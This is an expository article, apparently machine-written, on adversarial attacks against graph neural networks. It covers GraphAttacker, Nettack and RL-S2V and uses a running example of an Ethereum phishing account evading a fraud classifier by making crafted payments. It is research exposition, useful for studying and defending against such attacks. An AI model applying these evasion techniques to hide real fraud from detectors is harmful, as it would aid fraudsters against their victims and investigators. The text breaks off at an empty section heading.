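# GAN-based adversarial attacks on node classification, graph classification and link prediction

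## Graph learning tasks, adversarial changes and GANs

A graph is a set of nodes and the links between them. Accounts linked by payments form a graph, as do papers linked by citations and atoms linked by bonds. Machine learning models use graphs to spot fraudulent accounts, sort papers by topic and recommend new contacts. An adversarial attack on such a model is a small, deliberate change to the graph, such as a few added links, that makes the model give a wrong answer. Some of these attacks use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two neural networks train against each other. One generates altered graphs, and the other learns to distinguish them from the originals. *GraphAttacker* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) presents a framework that applies this method to node classification, graph classification and link prediction.

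### Graphs and graph convolution

A graph with $N$ nodes has an $N \times N$ adjacency matrix $A$, where $A_{ij}$ is 1 if a link joins nodes $i$ and $j$, and 0 otherwise. Each row of a second matrix, $X$, holds one node's features, such as which words occur in a paper's abstract or how often an account sends money. The pair $G = (A, X)$ is the model's whole input.

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a representation of each node, a short list of numbers, by combining the node's features with those of its neighbours. Many attacks take aim at the graph convolutional network (GCN), which Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, introduced. Each of its layers computes

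$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde{D}^{-1/2}\tilde{A}\tilde{D}^{-1/2}H^{(l)}W^{(l)}\right), \qquad H^{(0)} = X.$$

Here $\tilde{A} = A + I$ is the adjacency matrix with a self-link added to every node, so that a node's own features count. The diagonal matrix $\tilde{D}$ holds the degree $d_u$ of each node $u$, which is its number of links, including the self-link. Training sets the weights $W^{(l)}$, and $\sigma$ is a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative numbers with zero. Node $u$ receives a weighted sum of its own features and its neighbours', with neighbour $v$ weighted by $1/\sqrt{d_u d_v}$. A two-layer network, the usual choice, therefore uses information from nodes up to two links away.

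Three accounts are enough to see how this works and how it can go wrong. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ have one feature each, with values 1, 1 and −2, and let the only link join $a$ and $b$. Leave out $\sigma$, set $W$ to 1, and suppose that the model flags an account as fraudulent when its result is positive. Both $a$ and $b$ have degree 2, so the result for $a$ is $\frac{1}{2} \cdot 1 + \frac{1}{2} \cdot 1 = 1$, and the model flags it. Now add a link between $a$ and $c$. The degree of $a$ rises to 3 and that of $c$ to 2, and the result for $a$ becomes

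$$\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\cdot 1 + \tfrac{1}{\sqrt{6}}\cdot(-2) \approx -0.07.$$

The flag disappears even though the features of $a$ are unchanged. An account with many neighbours would be harder to shift, because each new neighbour would get a smaller weight. Fang, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Quantifying the Noise of Structural Perturbations on Graph Adversarial Attacks* for a one-layer network in which every added link carries the same amount of misleading information.

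### Three tasks on one payment network

The same node representations can serve several purposes. Liu, Zhao and Liu (2026), in *MUGEN*, write the three standard tasks as three output functions on top of one shared GNN:

$$\hat{y}_i^{\text{node}} = g_{\text{node}}(h_i), \qquad \hat{y}^{\text{graph}} = g_{\text{graph}}(\text{READOUT}(H)), \qquad \hat{y}_{ij}^{\text{link}} = g_{\text{link}}(\psi(h_i, h_j)).$$

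In node classification, the model predicts a node's class from its representation $h_i$, after training on a graph in which some nodes are labeled. In graph classification, the input is one of many separate graphs. A pooling step, READOUT, condenses all the graph's node representations $H$ into one, and the model outputs a class for the whole graph. In link prediction, a function $\psi$ combines the representations of two nodes, and the model outputs how likely they are to be linked.

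Phishing detection on Ethereum, a blockchain with a public ledger of payments, can be framed as node classification, graph classification or link prediction. A phishing account collects money from many victims, so the evidence lies in who pays it and how often. *Who Are the Phishers?* (2019) uses node classification, treating each account as a node that the model labels normal or phishing. *Beyond Node Attributes* (Tran, Duong and colleagues, 2026) examines a dataset of nearly 25 million accounts, of which only 2,763 are labeled, 1,206 of them as phishing. The median phishing account in this graph has 11 incoming records, compared with 2 for the median normal account.

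A large blockchain transaction network takes a lot of computation to process. Zhang and Chen (2021), in *Blockchain Phishing Scam Detection via Multi-channel Graph Classification*, instead treat phishing detection as graph classification by building and classifying a small graph of each user's transaction pattern.

Link prediction fits the problem less closely, since it predicts whether money will move between two accounts, not whether either account is fraudulent. Lin, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Modeling and Understanding Ethereum Transaction Records via A Complex Network Approach*, trained on the earlier half of the transfers in three samples of the network and predicted the later half. When they kept the time and amount of each transfer, their method ranked a real link above a false one about 90 to 94% of the time, compared with 80 to 86% for standard methods. They suggest that such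 forecasts could help investigators follow stolen money or stop a fraudster from cashing out. Chen and colleagues cite a different paper for the link prediction version of the problem, *T-EDGE* (Lin, Wu and colleagues, 2019), but its experiments classify accounts too.

### What the attacker can change and know

The victim model is the trained model whose predictions the attacker wants to make wrong. In an evasion attack, the attacker alters the input after the victim model is trained. In a poisoning attack, the attacker alters the data on which the victim model trains. *Exploiting Meta-Learning-based Poisoning Attacks for Graph Link Prediction* (Li, Zhuang et al., 2025) also distinguishes targeted from untargeted attacks. A targeted attack aims at particular nodes or links, while an untargeted one lowers overall accuracy.

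The boundary between evasion and poisoning is less clear on graphs, because a node classifier often trains on the same graph whose remaining nodes it must label. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) argue that poisoning is the realistic test in this setting, because the owner would retrain the model on the altered graph. An evasion result assumes that the owner keeps using the old model.

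Attackers also differ in how much access they have to the victim model. With white-box access, the attacker can inspect the model's weights and compute how its output responds to each input. With black-box access, the attacker sees at most the model's predictions, perhaps with a confidence for each class. Many levels of access fall between these two. Li and colleagues, for example, assume an attacker who has the full graph and knows the general type of model, but not its number of layers or its settings. Such an attacker can train a surrogate model, a stand-in for the victim, and craft the changes against it.

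The attack budget $\Delta$ is the largest number of changes the attacker may make. For an original graph $(A, X)$ and an altered one $(A', X')$ with 0-or-1 features, Zügner and colleagues require

$$\sum_{u}\sum_{i}|X_{ui} - X'_{ui}| + \sum_{u<v}|A_{uv} - A'_{uv}| \le \Delta.$$

The first sum counts altered features and the second counts links the attacker added or removed. In a real network, the attacker may be unable to make some of these changes. For example, a fraudster on Ethereum can make new payments but cannot erase old ones from the ledger.

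### Why gradients mislead on links

Attacks on images usually rely on the gradient, which gives the rate at which a model's error changes as each pixel changes. The attacker changes every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the error. Sun, Dou and colleagues (2018) note in *Adversarial Attack and Defense on Graph Data* that this approach is hard to transfer directly to graphs. One reason is that a link is either present or absent, so the attacker has to add a whole link, while the gradient describes the effect of adding a tiny fraction of one.

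The three accounts above show the error this can cause. If the link between $a$ and $c$ can grow smoothly from 0 to 1, the slope of the result for $a$ at 0 is about −1.79, and extrapolating from this slope gives a fall from 1 to −0.79. The true result is −0.07, because the new link also changes the degrees, and with them every other weight in the sum. The predicted change has the right sign here, but when Zügner and colleagues plotted gradients against the actual changes in loss, some of the gradients had the wrong sign.

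Checking every combination of changes is impractical. One of the citation networks has 2,810 nodes, so it has almost four million pairs of nodes, and the number of possible sets of changes grows rapidly with each additional change.

A common compromise is to let the entries vary continuously during the search and convert them to 0 or 1 at the end, but the conversion can undo the progress. Liu and colleagues measured this for categorical node features, which are discrete like links. On MUTAG, a dataset of small molecular graphs, 49.4% of the updates from an earlier method of this kind raised the quantity they were meant to lower.

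### Nettack

Nettack, introduced by Zügner and colleagues in 2018, computes the effect of each candidate link change exactly instead of using the gradient. This is computationally feasible because it works on a simplified surrogate, a two-layer GCN without the nonlinear function between the layers. The surrogate's class scores reduce to $\hat{A}^2XW$, where $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix, and a short formula can update them when a single link changes.

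Nettack uses a greedy search. Starting from the clean graph and a chosen target node, it scores every permitted change to one link or one feature by how far the change pushes the target towards a wrong class. It makes the best change, rescores the candidates, and repeats until the budget runs out. A statistical test ensures that permitted changes keep the degree distribution (how many nodes have each number of links) close to the original. Changes also must not give a node a feature that is unlikely to occur alongside those it already has. When Zügner and colleagues dropped the feature rule, the attack added words such as "david" to papers on neural networks.

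In the Nettack experiments, the attacker could make as many changes as the target node's degree plus two, and the victim model was retrained on each altered graph. On the citation network Cora-ML, Nettack cut the share of target nodes that a GCN labelled correctly from 90% to 1%, while adding random links to nodes of other classes left 61% correct. A gradient attack adapted from images left 3% correct on Cora-ML, but 41% on a network of political blogs, where Nettack left 6%, so gradients can evidently work on links, but not reliably. When the attacker could alter five neighbours of the target but not the target itself, the GCN still labelled 67% correctly on Cora-ML.

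Nettack is still used as a baseline, and *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) includes it among the attacks tested. However, its greedy search can miss a pair of changes that only work together, and it must start over for every target.

### Generative adversarial networks

A GAN replaces the search with a network that learns to produce the result. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014), in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, developed the idea for making artificial data such as images. A generator $G$ turns random noise $z$ into an artificial example $G(z)$. A discriminator $D$ takes an example $x$ and outputs the probability that it is real. The two train on one objective, which the discriminator's updates push up and the generator's push down:

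$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

The first term is high when $D$ gives real examples a probability near 1, and the second is high when it gives artificial ones a probability near 0. Goodfellow and colleagues compare the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to the police.

Training alternates between $k$ updates to the discriminator with the generator fixed and one update to the generator with the discriminator fixed. Goodfellow and colleagues used $k = 1$, since training the discriminator to its optimum each time would take too much computation and overfit a limited dataset. Early in training, the discriminator distinguishes the generator's poor output from real data so easily that $\log(1 - D(G(z)))$ is almost flat and gives the generator little to learn from. The researchers therefore train the generator to maximise $\log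 D(G(z))$ instead. In the ideal case, the artificial examples have the same distribution as the real ones, and the best possible discriminator outputs ½ for everything. The proof assumes networks of unlimited capacity, and in practice generators can end up repeating a few outputs.

In a GAN-based graph attack, the original graph serves as the real data and the altered graph as the artificial data. Other ways to keep an altered graph looking normal are a budget, which limits the number of changes regardless of where they fall, and a degree test, which checks one statistic. A similarity discriminator, trained to separate altered graphs from original ones, can detect patterns that no one specified as a rule, and its gradient guides the generator in removing them.

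A similarity discriminator alone would only train the generator to make ordinary graphs. GraphAttacker therefore adds an attack discriminator, a task model whose output gives the generator feedback on whether the altered graph misleads that model. The two signals can conflict, and neither guarantees anything about the finished graph, so Chen and colleagues check the budget and other limits after the generator has produced its output. Using a GAN does not remove the difficulty with discrete links either, because GraphAttacker's generator outputs values between 0 and 1 and then rounds them.

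### Three kinds of generality

An attack can be general in several senses, and evidence for one is not evidence for another. A task-adaptable attack is a method that the attacker reruns for each task with a different task model. In GraphAttacker, for example, the attacker keeps the design of the generator and the similarity discriminator, swaps in an attack discriminator for the new task, and trains again, which produces a separate altered graph for each task. *Deep Learning on Graphs* (2018), a survey, describes an earlier attack by Dai and colleagues, from the same year as Nettack, that changed only links and worked on both node and graph classification.

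In cross-model transfer, a graph altered to mislead one model also misleads another model on the same task. Nettack crafted its changes against the simplified surrogate, but on Cora-ML they also cut the share of targets classified correctly by a column network, a different kind of GNN, from 84% to 17%. For DeepWalk, which learns node representations from random walks without labels, the share fell from 82% to 2%. The effect was weaker on the political blogs, where the column network still labelled 47% of the targets correctly.

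Cross-task transfer means that a graph altered to attack one task, or no particular task, also harms performance on a different task. *Task and Model Agnostic Adversarial Attack on Graph Neural Networks* (Sharma, Verma and colleagues, 2021) presents TANDIS, an attack designed for such transfer. The attacker distorts the neighbourhood of a target node without knowing which task or model will use the graph.

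The difference matters to the Ethereum fraudster because an exchange might run a node classifier and an investigator a link predictor on the same ledger. A task-adaptable attack would give the fraudster a separate set of payments to make against each model. A single set would mislead both only if there were cross-task transfer.

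## GraphAttacker: how its generator and two discriminators are trained

Chen and colleagues posted the first version of GraphAttacker in January 2021, presenting it as an answer to attacks that worked on only one task. The version they published that November in *IEEE Transactions on Network Science and Engineering* puts more weight on variety, because defenders who train models on attacked graphs need many kinds of attack.

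GraphAttacker's arrangement of a generator, a similarity discriminator and an attack discriminator already existed for images. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) introduced AdvGAN, whose generator outputs a small change to an image. A discriminator compares the changed image with real ones, and the model under attack serves as the attack discriminator. *MolGAN* (2018) used three networks on graphs, but to design molecules, and its third network scores each molecule for properties such as solubility. GraphAttacker uses the arrangement to attack graph models and makes the attack discriminator replaceable.

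### Cutting out a subgraph

A generator that outputs a whole graph has to produce a value for every pair of nodes. Cora, a citation network of 2,708 papers, has almost 3.7 million pairs. To save computation, Chen and colleagues work on a $K$-hop subgraph, which contains the target node and every node within $K$ links of it.

Nodes this close together often belong to the same class, so the generator would have few nodes of other classes to link the target to. In the earlier example with three accounts, a link to a very different account removed the fraud flag. Chen and colleagues therefore add randomly chosen nodes from other classes until these make up 20% of the subgraph, so a neighbourhood of 80 nodes gets 20 more. The attacker has to know or predict nodes' classes to choose which ones to add.

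Once an altered subgraph misleads the model, it replaces the original subgraph in the full graph. The attacker then needs to test the result again on the full graph, because nodes can have more neighbours there than in the subgraph, and the attack may stop working. Suppose the target has two neighbours, and the attack links it to an added node that has no other links in the subgraph. Counting self-links, the two nodes have degrees 4 and 2, so a GCN gives the new neighbour a weight of $1/\sqrt{8} \approx 0.35$. If the added node has five other neighbours in the full graph, its degree there is 7 and the weight falls to $1/\sqrt{28} \approx 0.19$. Those five neighbours are also within two links of the target, so a two-layer network mixes in their features too.

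### The generator

The generator's first part is a feature extractor, a two-layer GCN that computes

$$Z = \text{softmax}\left(\hat{A}\,\sigma(\hat{A}XW^{(0)})\,W^{(1)}\right).$$

Here $\hat{A}$ is the normalised adjacency matrix and $\sigma$ replaces negative numbers with zero. $Z$ has a row of $d$ numbers for each of the $n$ nodes, and the softmax makes the numbers in each row positive and sum to 1.

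The second part rebuilds the graph from $Z$ using two expansion matrices. $W_A$ has $d$ rows and one column per node, and $W_X$ has $d$ rows and one column per feature:

$$A'_{\text{soft}} = S\left(\frac{ZW_A + (ZW_A)^{T}}{2}\right), \qquad X'_{\text{soft}} = S(ZW_X).$$

Averaging $ZW_A$ with its transpose gives the link from $i$ to $j$ the same score as the link from $j$ to $i$. The sigmoid function $S(s) = 1/(1+e^{-s})$ then turns each score into a value between 0 and 1, and values above 0.5 become 1 while the rest become 0. Since $S(0) = 0.5$, a link exists in the altered graph exactly when its score is positive.

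Unlike the generator of Goodfellow and colleagues, GraphAttacker's generator takes no random noise as input, so it always produces the same altered graph when its weights are fixed. Varying the output requires different settings or different random initial values for the expansion matrices.

The generator is also specific to one subgraph, because each column of $W_A$ belongs to a particular node. Chen and colleagues' algorithm trains the expansion matrices from scratch for each target. A trained AdvGAN generator, by contrast, works on new images, and took less than 0.01 seconds to process 1,000 of them in Xiao and colleagues' tests. In this respect, GraphAttacker is closer to Nettack, which also starts over for every target.

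The random start also means that GraphAttacker's generator first has to learn to rebuild the graph it is supposed to alter slightly. If the initial values are centred on zero, about half of all scores are positive, so the first altered graph links about half of all pairs of nodes. In a subgraph of 100 nodes, that is roughly 2,475 of 4,950 possible links, far more than a citation network normally has. Nettack avoids this by starting from the clean graph and making one change at a time, and AdvGAN by adding its output to the original image.

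### One update on four nodes

A subgraph of four nodes is enough to follow an update. Let node 1 be the target. Nodes 1, 2 and 3 are all linked to each other, and node 4, which comes from another class, has no links. With $d = 2$, let the feature extractor give nodes 1 and 2 the representation (0.8, 0.2), node 3 (0.4, 0.6) and node 4 (0.2, 0.8). Suppose that training so far has produced

$$W_A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 & -1.2 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 & -1.2 \end{pmatrix}.$$

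The two numbers for each node sum to 1, so every row of $ZW_A$ is (1, 1, 1, −1.2). Any pair among the first three nodes has a score of 1, and any pair that includes node 4 has a score of $(1 - 1.2)/2 = -0.1$. The sigmoid turns these into 0.731 and 0.475. If we ignore the diagonal, rounding these values gives back the original graph.

Now suppose the generator's loss falls at a rate of 3.2 as the value for the pair 1–4 rises, and the other pairs do not affect the loss. The slope of the sigmoid at this point is $0.475 \times 0.525 \approx 0.249$, and the averaging multiplies the gradient by ½. With a step size of 1, the update adds about $3.2 \times 0.249 \times \frac{1}{2} \approx 0.40$ times node 1's representation to column 4, and the same multiple of node 4's representation to column 1. Column 4 changes from (−1.2, −1.2) to (−0.88, −1.12), and column 1 from (1, 1) to (1.08, 1.32).

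| Pair | Score before | Score after | Value before | Value after | Link after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | −0.10 | 0.17 | 0.475 | 0.543 | added |
| 2–4 | −0.10 | 0.04 | 0.475 | 0.509 | added |
| 3–4 | −0.10 | −0.01 | 0.475 | 0.497 | still absent |
| 1–2 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 0.731 | 0.743 | kept |
| 1–3 | 1.00 | 1.11 | 0.731 | 0.752 | kept |

The gradient pointed only toward adding the link 1–4, but the update also added 2–4 because both scores depend on column 4 and node 2 has the same representation as node 1. Unless a later update removes the extra link, the attack uses two changes from its budget when one might have been enough. Nettack avoids this side effect because it scores each change separately.

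### The four training steps

Let $G$ be the original subgraph, $G'$ the altered subgraph after rounding, and $G'_{\text{soft}}$ the same subgraph before rounding. The target's true class is $y$, and $t$ is the wrong class the attacker wants the model to output. $D_{\text{sim}}$ is the similarity discriminator's probability that a subgraph is the original. $D_{\text{att}}^{y}$ and $D_{\text{att}}^{t}$ are the attack discriminator's probabilities for classes $y$ and $t$. Each step updates one network and holds another fixed.

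| Network updated | Network held fixed | Objective |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity discriminator | Generator | maximise $\log D_{\text{sim}}(G) + \log(1 - D_{\text{sim}}(G'))$ |
| Generator | Similarity discriminator | minimise $\log(1 - D_{\text{sim}}(G'))$ |
| Attack discriminator | Generator | maximise $\log D_{\text{att}}^{y}(G) + \log(1 - D_{\text{att}}^{y}(G'))$ |
| Generator | Attack discriminator | minimise $\log(1 - D_{\text{att}}^{t}(G'_{\text{soft}}))$ |

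The two similarity steps are the same as in an ordinary GAN, except that the real data are one subgraph instead of a large collection. The generator therefore does best against the similarity discriminator by copying that subgraph exactly. The attack discriminator pushes the generator's output away from an exact copy, towards a graph on which the wrong class $t$ gets a high probability.

The generator's similarity loss uses the rounded graph $G'$. Rounding has a slope of zero everywhere except at the threshold, so the formula, taken literally, gives the generator no gradient from the similarity discriminator. The attack loss avoids this by using $G'_{\text{soft}}$. A working implementation must either use $G'_{\text{soft}}$ in the similarity loss too or substitute an approximate gradient for the rounding.

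Both of the generator's losses also have the form $\log(1-p)$, which Goodfellow and colleagues replaced with $\log p$ in practice. When the attack discriminator gives the wrong class a probability of 0.01, the slope of $\log(1-p)$ with respect to that class's score has magnitude 0.01, compared with 0.99 for $\log p$. The attack signal is therefore weakest for targets that the model classifies correctly with high confidence.

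### The order of training and the stopping rule

Chen and colleagues begin by training the victim model and the feature extractor on the original graph. They then fill the expansion matrices with random values and repeat the following round:

1. Update the similarity discriminator $k_{SD}$ times.
2. Update the generator $k_{MAG}$ times against the similarity discriminator.
3. Repeat $k_{AD}$ times: update the attack discriminator, then update the generator against it.
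4. Generate a new altered graph and check it.

Training stops when the altered graph misleads the model and satisfies three stealth limits: the attack budget, the degree test from Nettack and the similarity modification ratio, which measures how much the target's average similarity to its neighbours has changed. Otherwise another round begins. After a maximum number of rounds, the algorithm returns the latest graph, even if it has failed a check.

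The losses do not include the limits, so a failed check gives no signal for improving the generator. The next round of training is the same whether a successful graph exceeds the budget by one change or by a hundred.

AdvGAN's loss penalises changes above a chosen size, and GraphAttacker could combine such a penalty with its final check. Xiao and colleagues also found that, for images, a discriminator that favours realistic results made the attack more effective. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, AdvGAN succeeded 98.3% of the time with the full loss and 91.1% with the size penalty but no discriminator, under the same limit on pixel changes.

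### What the generator may change

The attacker can choose among three strategies. A structure attack uses the new links and keeps the original features, while a feature attack uses the new features and keeps the original links. A hybrid attack uses both the new links and the new features, and the attack discriminator's gradients determine how the changes are divided between them. Chen and colleagues expect the hybrid attack to be the most effective in most cases. The generator rounds features to 0 or 1, so it suits yes-or-no features such as whether a word occurs in a paper. It cannot output the number of payments an account makes, or their amounts, unless the attacker first converts them to yes-or-no features.

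A separate setting, the attack scale, determines where the changes may fall:

- A direct attack changes only the target's own links or features.
- An indirect attack leaves the target alone and changes links or features among the other nodes in the subgraph.
- An unlimited attack may change any link or node in the subgraph.

In the four-node example, only a direct attack could use the new link 1–4, and only an indirect attack could use 2–4. For the Ethereum fraudster, a direct attack means making payments to or from the phishing account, and an indirect one means using nearby accounts instead. Indirect attacks are harder because the changes reach the target only through intermediate nodes, which is also why Nettack did much worse when it could alter only a target's neighbours.

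### Changing the task

Only the attack discriminator's design changes from task to task. For node classification, Chen and colleagues use a two-layer GCN with the same structure as the feature extractor. For graph classification, the attack discriminator takes the whole graph and outputs a probability for each graph class, so $y$ and $t$ are graph classes. For link prediction, it outputs whether the target link exists.

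Each run has a single attack discriminator, so none of the four losses involves a second task. The training therefore gives no reason to expect that an attack on one task will transfer to another. Payments that hide an account from a node classifier might not affect a link predictor, or could even make its predictions more accurate.

### Reading a graph as a list of numbers

The similarity discriminator does not depend on the task, so it can stay the same across tasks. It is a small network with one hidden layer. For a structure attack, its input is the rows of the adjacency matrix joined into one list, which is 0110 1010 1100 0000 in the four-node example. If node 4 comes first instead of last, the input becomes 0000 0011 0101 0110, even though the graph is the same. *GRL Book Chapter 5 GNNs*, a textbook chapter on graph neural networks, uses this design to illustrate how a network can depend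 on an arbitrary ordering of the nodes.

Depending on node order does little harm while GraphAttacker trains on one target, because the original and altered subgraphs list their nodes in the same order. But it makes the similarity discriminator useless for any other subgraph, where the same position in the list stands for a different pair of nodes. Because the discriminator is trained on only one original subgraph and altered versions of it, it can also succeed by memorising the original links. A fraud analyst who has never seen the original network would have to look for structures that are unusual in general, which the discriminator is not trained to find.

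The published formula restricts it further. It has no nonlinear function between the hidden layer and the output, so the two layers reduce to one weighted sum:

$$D_{\text{sim}}(G) = S\left(W_1(W_0h + b_0) + b_1\right) = S(w \cdot h + b), \qquad w = W_1W_0.$$

Here $h$ is the list of matrix entries. Such a network can weight each link separately, but it cannot detect when several ordinary links together form an unusual pattern. An implementation with a nonlinear function in the hidden layer would not have this restriction.

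The size of the first layer is also a problem, because it needs a weight from each of the $n^2$ entries to each hidden unit, so doubling the number of nodes quadruples the number of weights. With 64 hidden units, a subgraph of 100 nodes needs 640,000 weights in this layer. All of Cora, which has only 5,429 links, would need about 469 million, or 1.9 gigabytes at four bytes each. In practice, the discriminator therefore needs subgraphs as much as the generator does.

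A graph network would solve both problems, because it applies the same weights to every node and can pool the results regardless of their order. *MolGAN* had already used graph networks for its discriminator and reward network in 2018.

### Confidence scores are not enough for the generator

When the victim model has already been trained, Chen and colleagues use it directly as the attack discriminator and skip that discriminator's update. They write that the attack then needs only the victim's confidence scores, without any knowledge of its structure or weights. The generator's update needs more than that. For a structure attack with loss $L$, the chain rule gives

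$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial W_A} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial D_{\text{att}}^{t}} \cdot \frac{\partial D_{\text{att}}^{t}}{\partial A'_{\text{soft}}} \cdot \frac{\partial A'_{\text{soft}}}{\partial W_A}.$$

The attacker can compute the first factor from the confidence score alone and the last from the generator. The middle factor is the rate at which the victim's output changes with each link, and computing it requires the victim's weights, which means white-box access.

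The attacker could estimate the middle factor by changing one node pair at a time and querying the victim again. In a subgraph of 100 nodes, this takes 4,950 extra queries for a single generator update. The queries would also contain fractional links, such as 0.475 of a link, which a fraud detector that reads payments from a public ledger cannot take as input.

Some attacks do work from confidence scores. *Adversarial Attack on Graph Structured Data* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2018) used a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered graphs, selects those that most increase the victim's error, and combines and varies them. It needs no gradients and, with 100 candidates and 10 rounds, scores about 1,000 complete graphs per target. *MolGAN* had a similar problem, because external software provided its chemical scores without gradients. Its reward network learns to predict the scores,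 and the generator trains on the gradients of the predictions. An attacker could train a surrogate model on the victim's outputs in the same way.

### Training the attack discriminator away from the victim

If the attacker has no trained victim model to use as the attack discriminator, GraphAttacker trains a surrogate GCN instead. The surrogate's loss falls when it gives the true class a high probability on the original subgraph and a low probability on the altered one. This objective is odd because the surrogate is meant to predict the victim's output on an altered graph, and that output is still the true class until the attack succeeds.

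Let $v$ be the victim's probability for the true class on an altered graph, let $a$ be the surrogate's probability, and let $s$ be the surrogate's score for that class before the softmax. On altered graphs, the direction of GraphAttacker's update is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial s}\log(1 - a) = -a.$$

If the surrogate were instead trained on the victim's outputs with the usual cross-entropy loss, the direction would be $v - a$.

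Suppose the surrogate starts as a perfect copy of the victim and $v = a = 0.9$, so the attack has not yet worked. Learning from the victim's answers would leave the surrogate unchanged, since $v - a = 0$. GraphAttacker's update instead lowers $a$, and on altered graphs it continues until $a$ reaches 0, which widens the gap between the surrogate and the victim from 0 to 0.9. The two rules agree only when $v$ is close to 0, where the victim no longer predicts the true class and the attack has already worked.

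The formula for the ideal discriminator, which Goodfellow and colleagues derived, shows where this leads. With unlimited capacity, the surrogate's best true-class probability for any graph is

$$\frac{p_{\text{real}}}{p_{\text{real}} + p_{\text{gen}}},$$

where $p_{\text{real}}$ and $p_{\text{gen}}$ are the probabilities that the graph comes up as an original and as a generated example. This is 1 for the original subgraph and 0 for any altered one, provided the generator no longer outputs the original. A single irrelevant link would lower the score as much as a link that really misleads the victim. The surrogate would have become a second similarity discriminator.

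Chen and colleagues describe training as a non-cooperative game among three players. With only two classes, however, $1 - D_{\text{att}}^{t} = D_{\text{att}}^{y}$, so on altered graphs the generator and the attack discriminator are both trained to lower the same true-class probability. The two therefore cooperate on these graphs, and the generator can get a low loss without misleading the victim.

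The drift may be small in practice. A two-layer GCN cannot easily produce opposite predictions for two almost identical graphs, and the loss term for the original subgraph also limits the drift. A few updates per round may change the GCN only slightly. The final check also protects against false successes, as long as it uses the victim and not the surrogate, but the attack could still follow poor gradients for many rounds.

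AdvGAN's black-box version does use the victim's outputs. In each round, Xiao and colleagues queried the victim on the newly generated images and trained the surrogate to match its outputs on both these and the original images. They compared this with a fixed surrogate, trained only on the victim's outputs for ordinary images. Against three MNIST models, the updated surrogate gave success rates of 90.1 to 94.0%, and the fixed one 30.7 to 87.3%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, the rates for two models were 78.5% and 81.8% with updates but only 10.3% and 13.3% without. A surrogate that matches the victim well on ordinary inputs can evidently match it poorly on altered ones. GraphAttacker's loss also trains the surrogate on altered inputs, but with the label the attacker wants instead of the victim's output.

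### Was it the first multi-task attack?

Chen and colleagues call GraphAttacker the first general framework for attacking multiple graph tasks. In their comparison of earlier methods, they list one that attacks two tasks, DICE, which is a simple rule that removes links within a class and adds links between classes. The attack that Dai and colleagues published in 2018 is a stronger challenge to the claim, because it learns to attack both node and graph classification.

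RL-S2V uses reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program adds or removes one link at a time until it has made a fixed number of changes. It then receives a reward of 1 if the victim model's prediction is wrong and −1 if it is right, so the attack needs only the model's predicted label.

Choosing among all pairs of nodes would be slow, and Dai and colleagues split each choice in two. Let $g$ be the partly altered graph together with the target. One function, $Q_1$, scores each node $u$ as the first end of the link, and another, $Q_2$, scores each node $w$ as the second end once $u$ is fixed:

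$$Q_1(g, u) = \max_{w} Q_2(g, u, w).$$

Both functions estimate the final reward, assuming the program makes the best choices from there on. On a graph the size of Cora, the program scores 5,416 options per change instead of 7.3 million ordered pairs of nodes. A GNN computes the scores from the nodes' representations. Dai and colleagues switch between tasks by changing the victim model and the graph summary given to the functions. The summary covers all nodes for graph classification, and the target node and its neighbourhood for node classification.

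For node classification, the attack could delete only one link within two links of the target. On Cora, this cut a GCN's accuracy from 81.0% to 71.2%, and trying every permitted deletion would have cut it to 70.7%. On a network of online shopping transactions with almost 2.4 million nodes, where the model had to find abnormal transactions, accuracy fell from 88.7% to 85.4%.

For graph classification, the victim model classified random graphs by their number of connected components, from one to three. The attack could make only changes that preserved this number. On graphs of 40 to 50 nodes, it cut the accuracy of four versions of the victim from 93–98% to 49–61%, while random changes cut it to 74–86%. On graphs of 15 to 20 nodes, however, the version with the most layers kept an accuracy of 91% under attack.

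Dai and colleagues also used the trained program on new graphs and nodes without access to the victim model. On 40- to 50-node graphs, accuracy again fell to 45–60%. On new Cora nodes, it fell from 80.2% to 75.0%, about half the drop that the best possible deletion would have caused. GraphAttacker can't be reused this way, because its expansion matrices work only for the subgraph they were trained on.

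Graph classification counts as a second task for RL-S2V, although *Reinforcement Learning For Data Poisoning on Graph Neural Networks* (2021) calls that part "an afterthought". Dai and colleagues tested this task only on artificial graphs, but they defined the attack for it separately, ran it at three graph sizes and tested it on unseen graphs.

GraphAttacker covers all three tasks and can alter both links and features, whereas RL-S2V did not cover link prediction and changed only links. Chen and colleagues can fairly claim this wider range and the use of a GAN to produce the changes, but they were not the first to adapt one learned attack to more than one graph task.

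## GraphAttacker: results on the three tasks

Chen and colleagues tested GraphAttacker on 13 datasets. For node classification they used the citation networks Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed and a network of political blogs. For graph classification they used six collections of small graphs: four of proteins (PROTEINS, PROTEINS-full, D&D and ENZYMES), one of molecules (NCI1) and one of film data (IMDB-BINARY). For link prediction they used Cora again, along with NS (co-authorships among network scientists), Yeast (protein interactions) and Facebook (friendships). None of the datasets contains payments, although phishing detection on Ethereum is one of their motivating examples.

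### What counts as a success

Chen and colleagues chose 20 targets from each class, for a total of 140 papers in Cora and 40 blogs in the political network. GraphAttacker could generate up to 20 altered graphs for each target, and the attack counted as a success if any of them misled the victim. This rule can raise the success rate a lot. If each attempt had an independent 20% chance, at least one of the 20 would succeed 98.8% of the time. GraphAttacker's attempts are probably not independent, so the real benefit is smaller. An attack that computes one answer from fixed gradients gets no benefit. The rule also has no penalty for failed attempts, although on Ethereum each one would leave its payments on the ledger.

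For ENZYMES, Chen and colleagues describe attacking 20 test-set graphs from each of the six classes, or 120 in total. The test set holds only 10% of the 600 graphs, or 60, so they must have attacked fewer graphs than they describe or included some from outside the test set.

### Baselines and victim models

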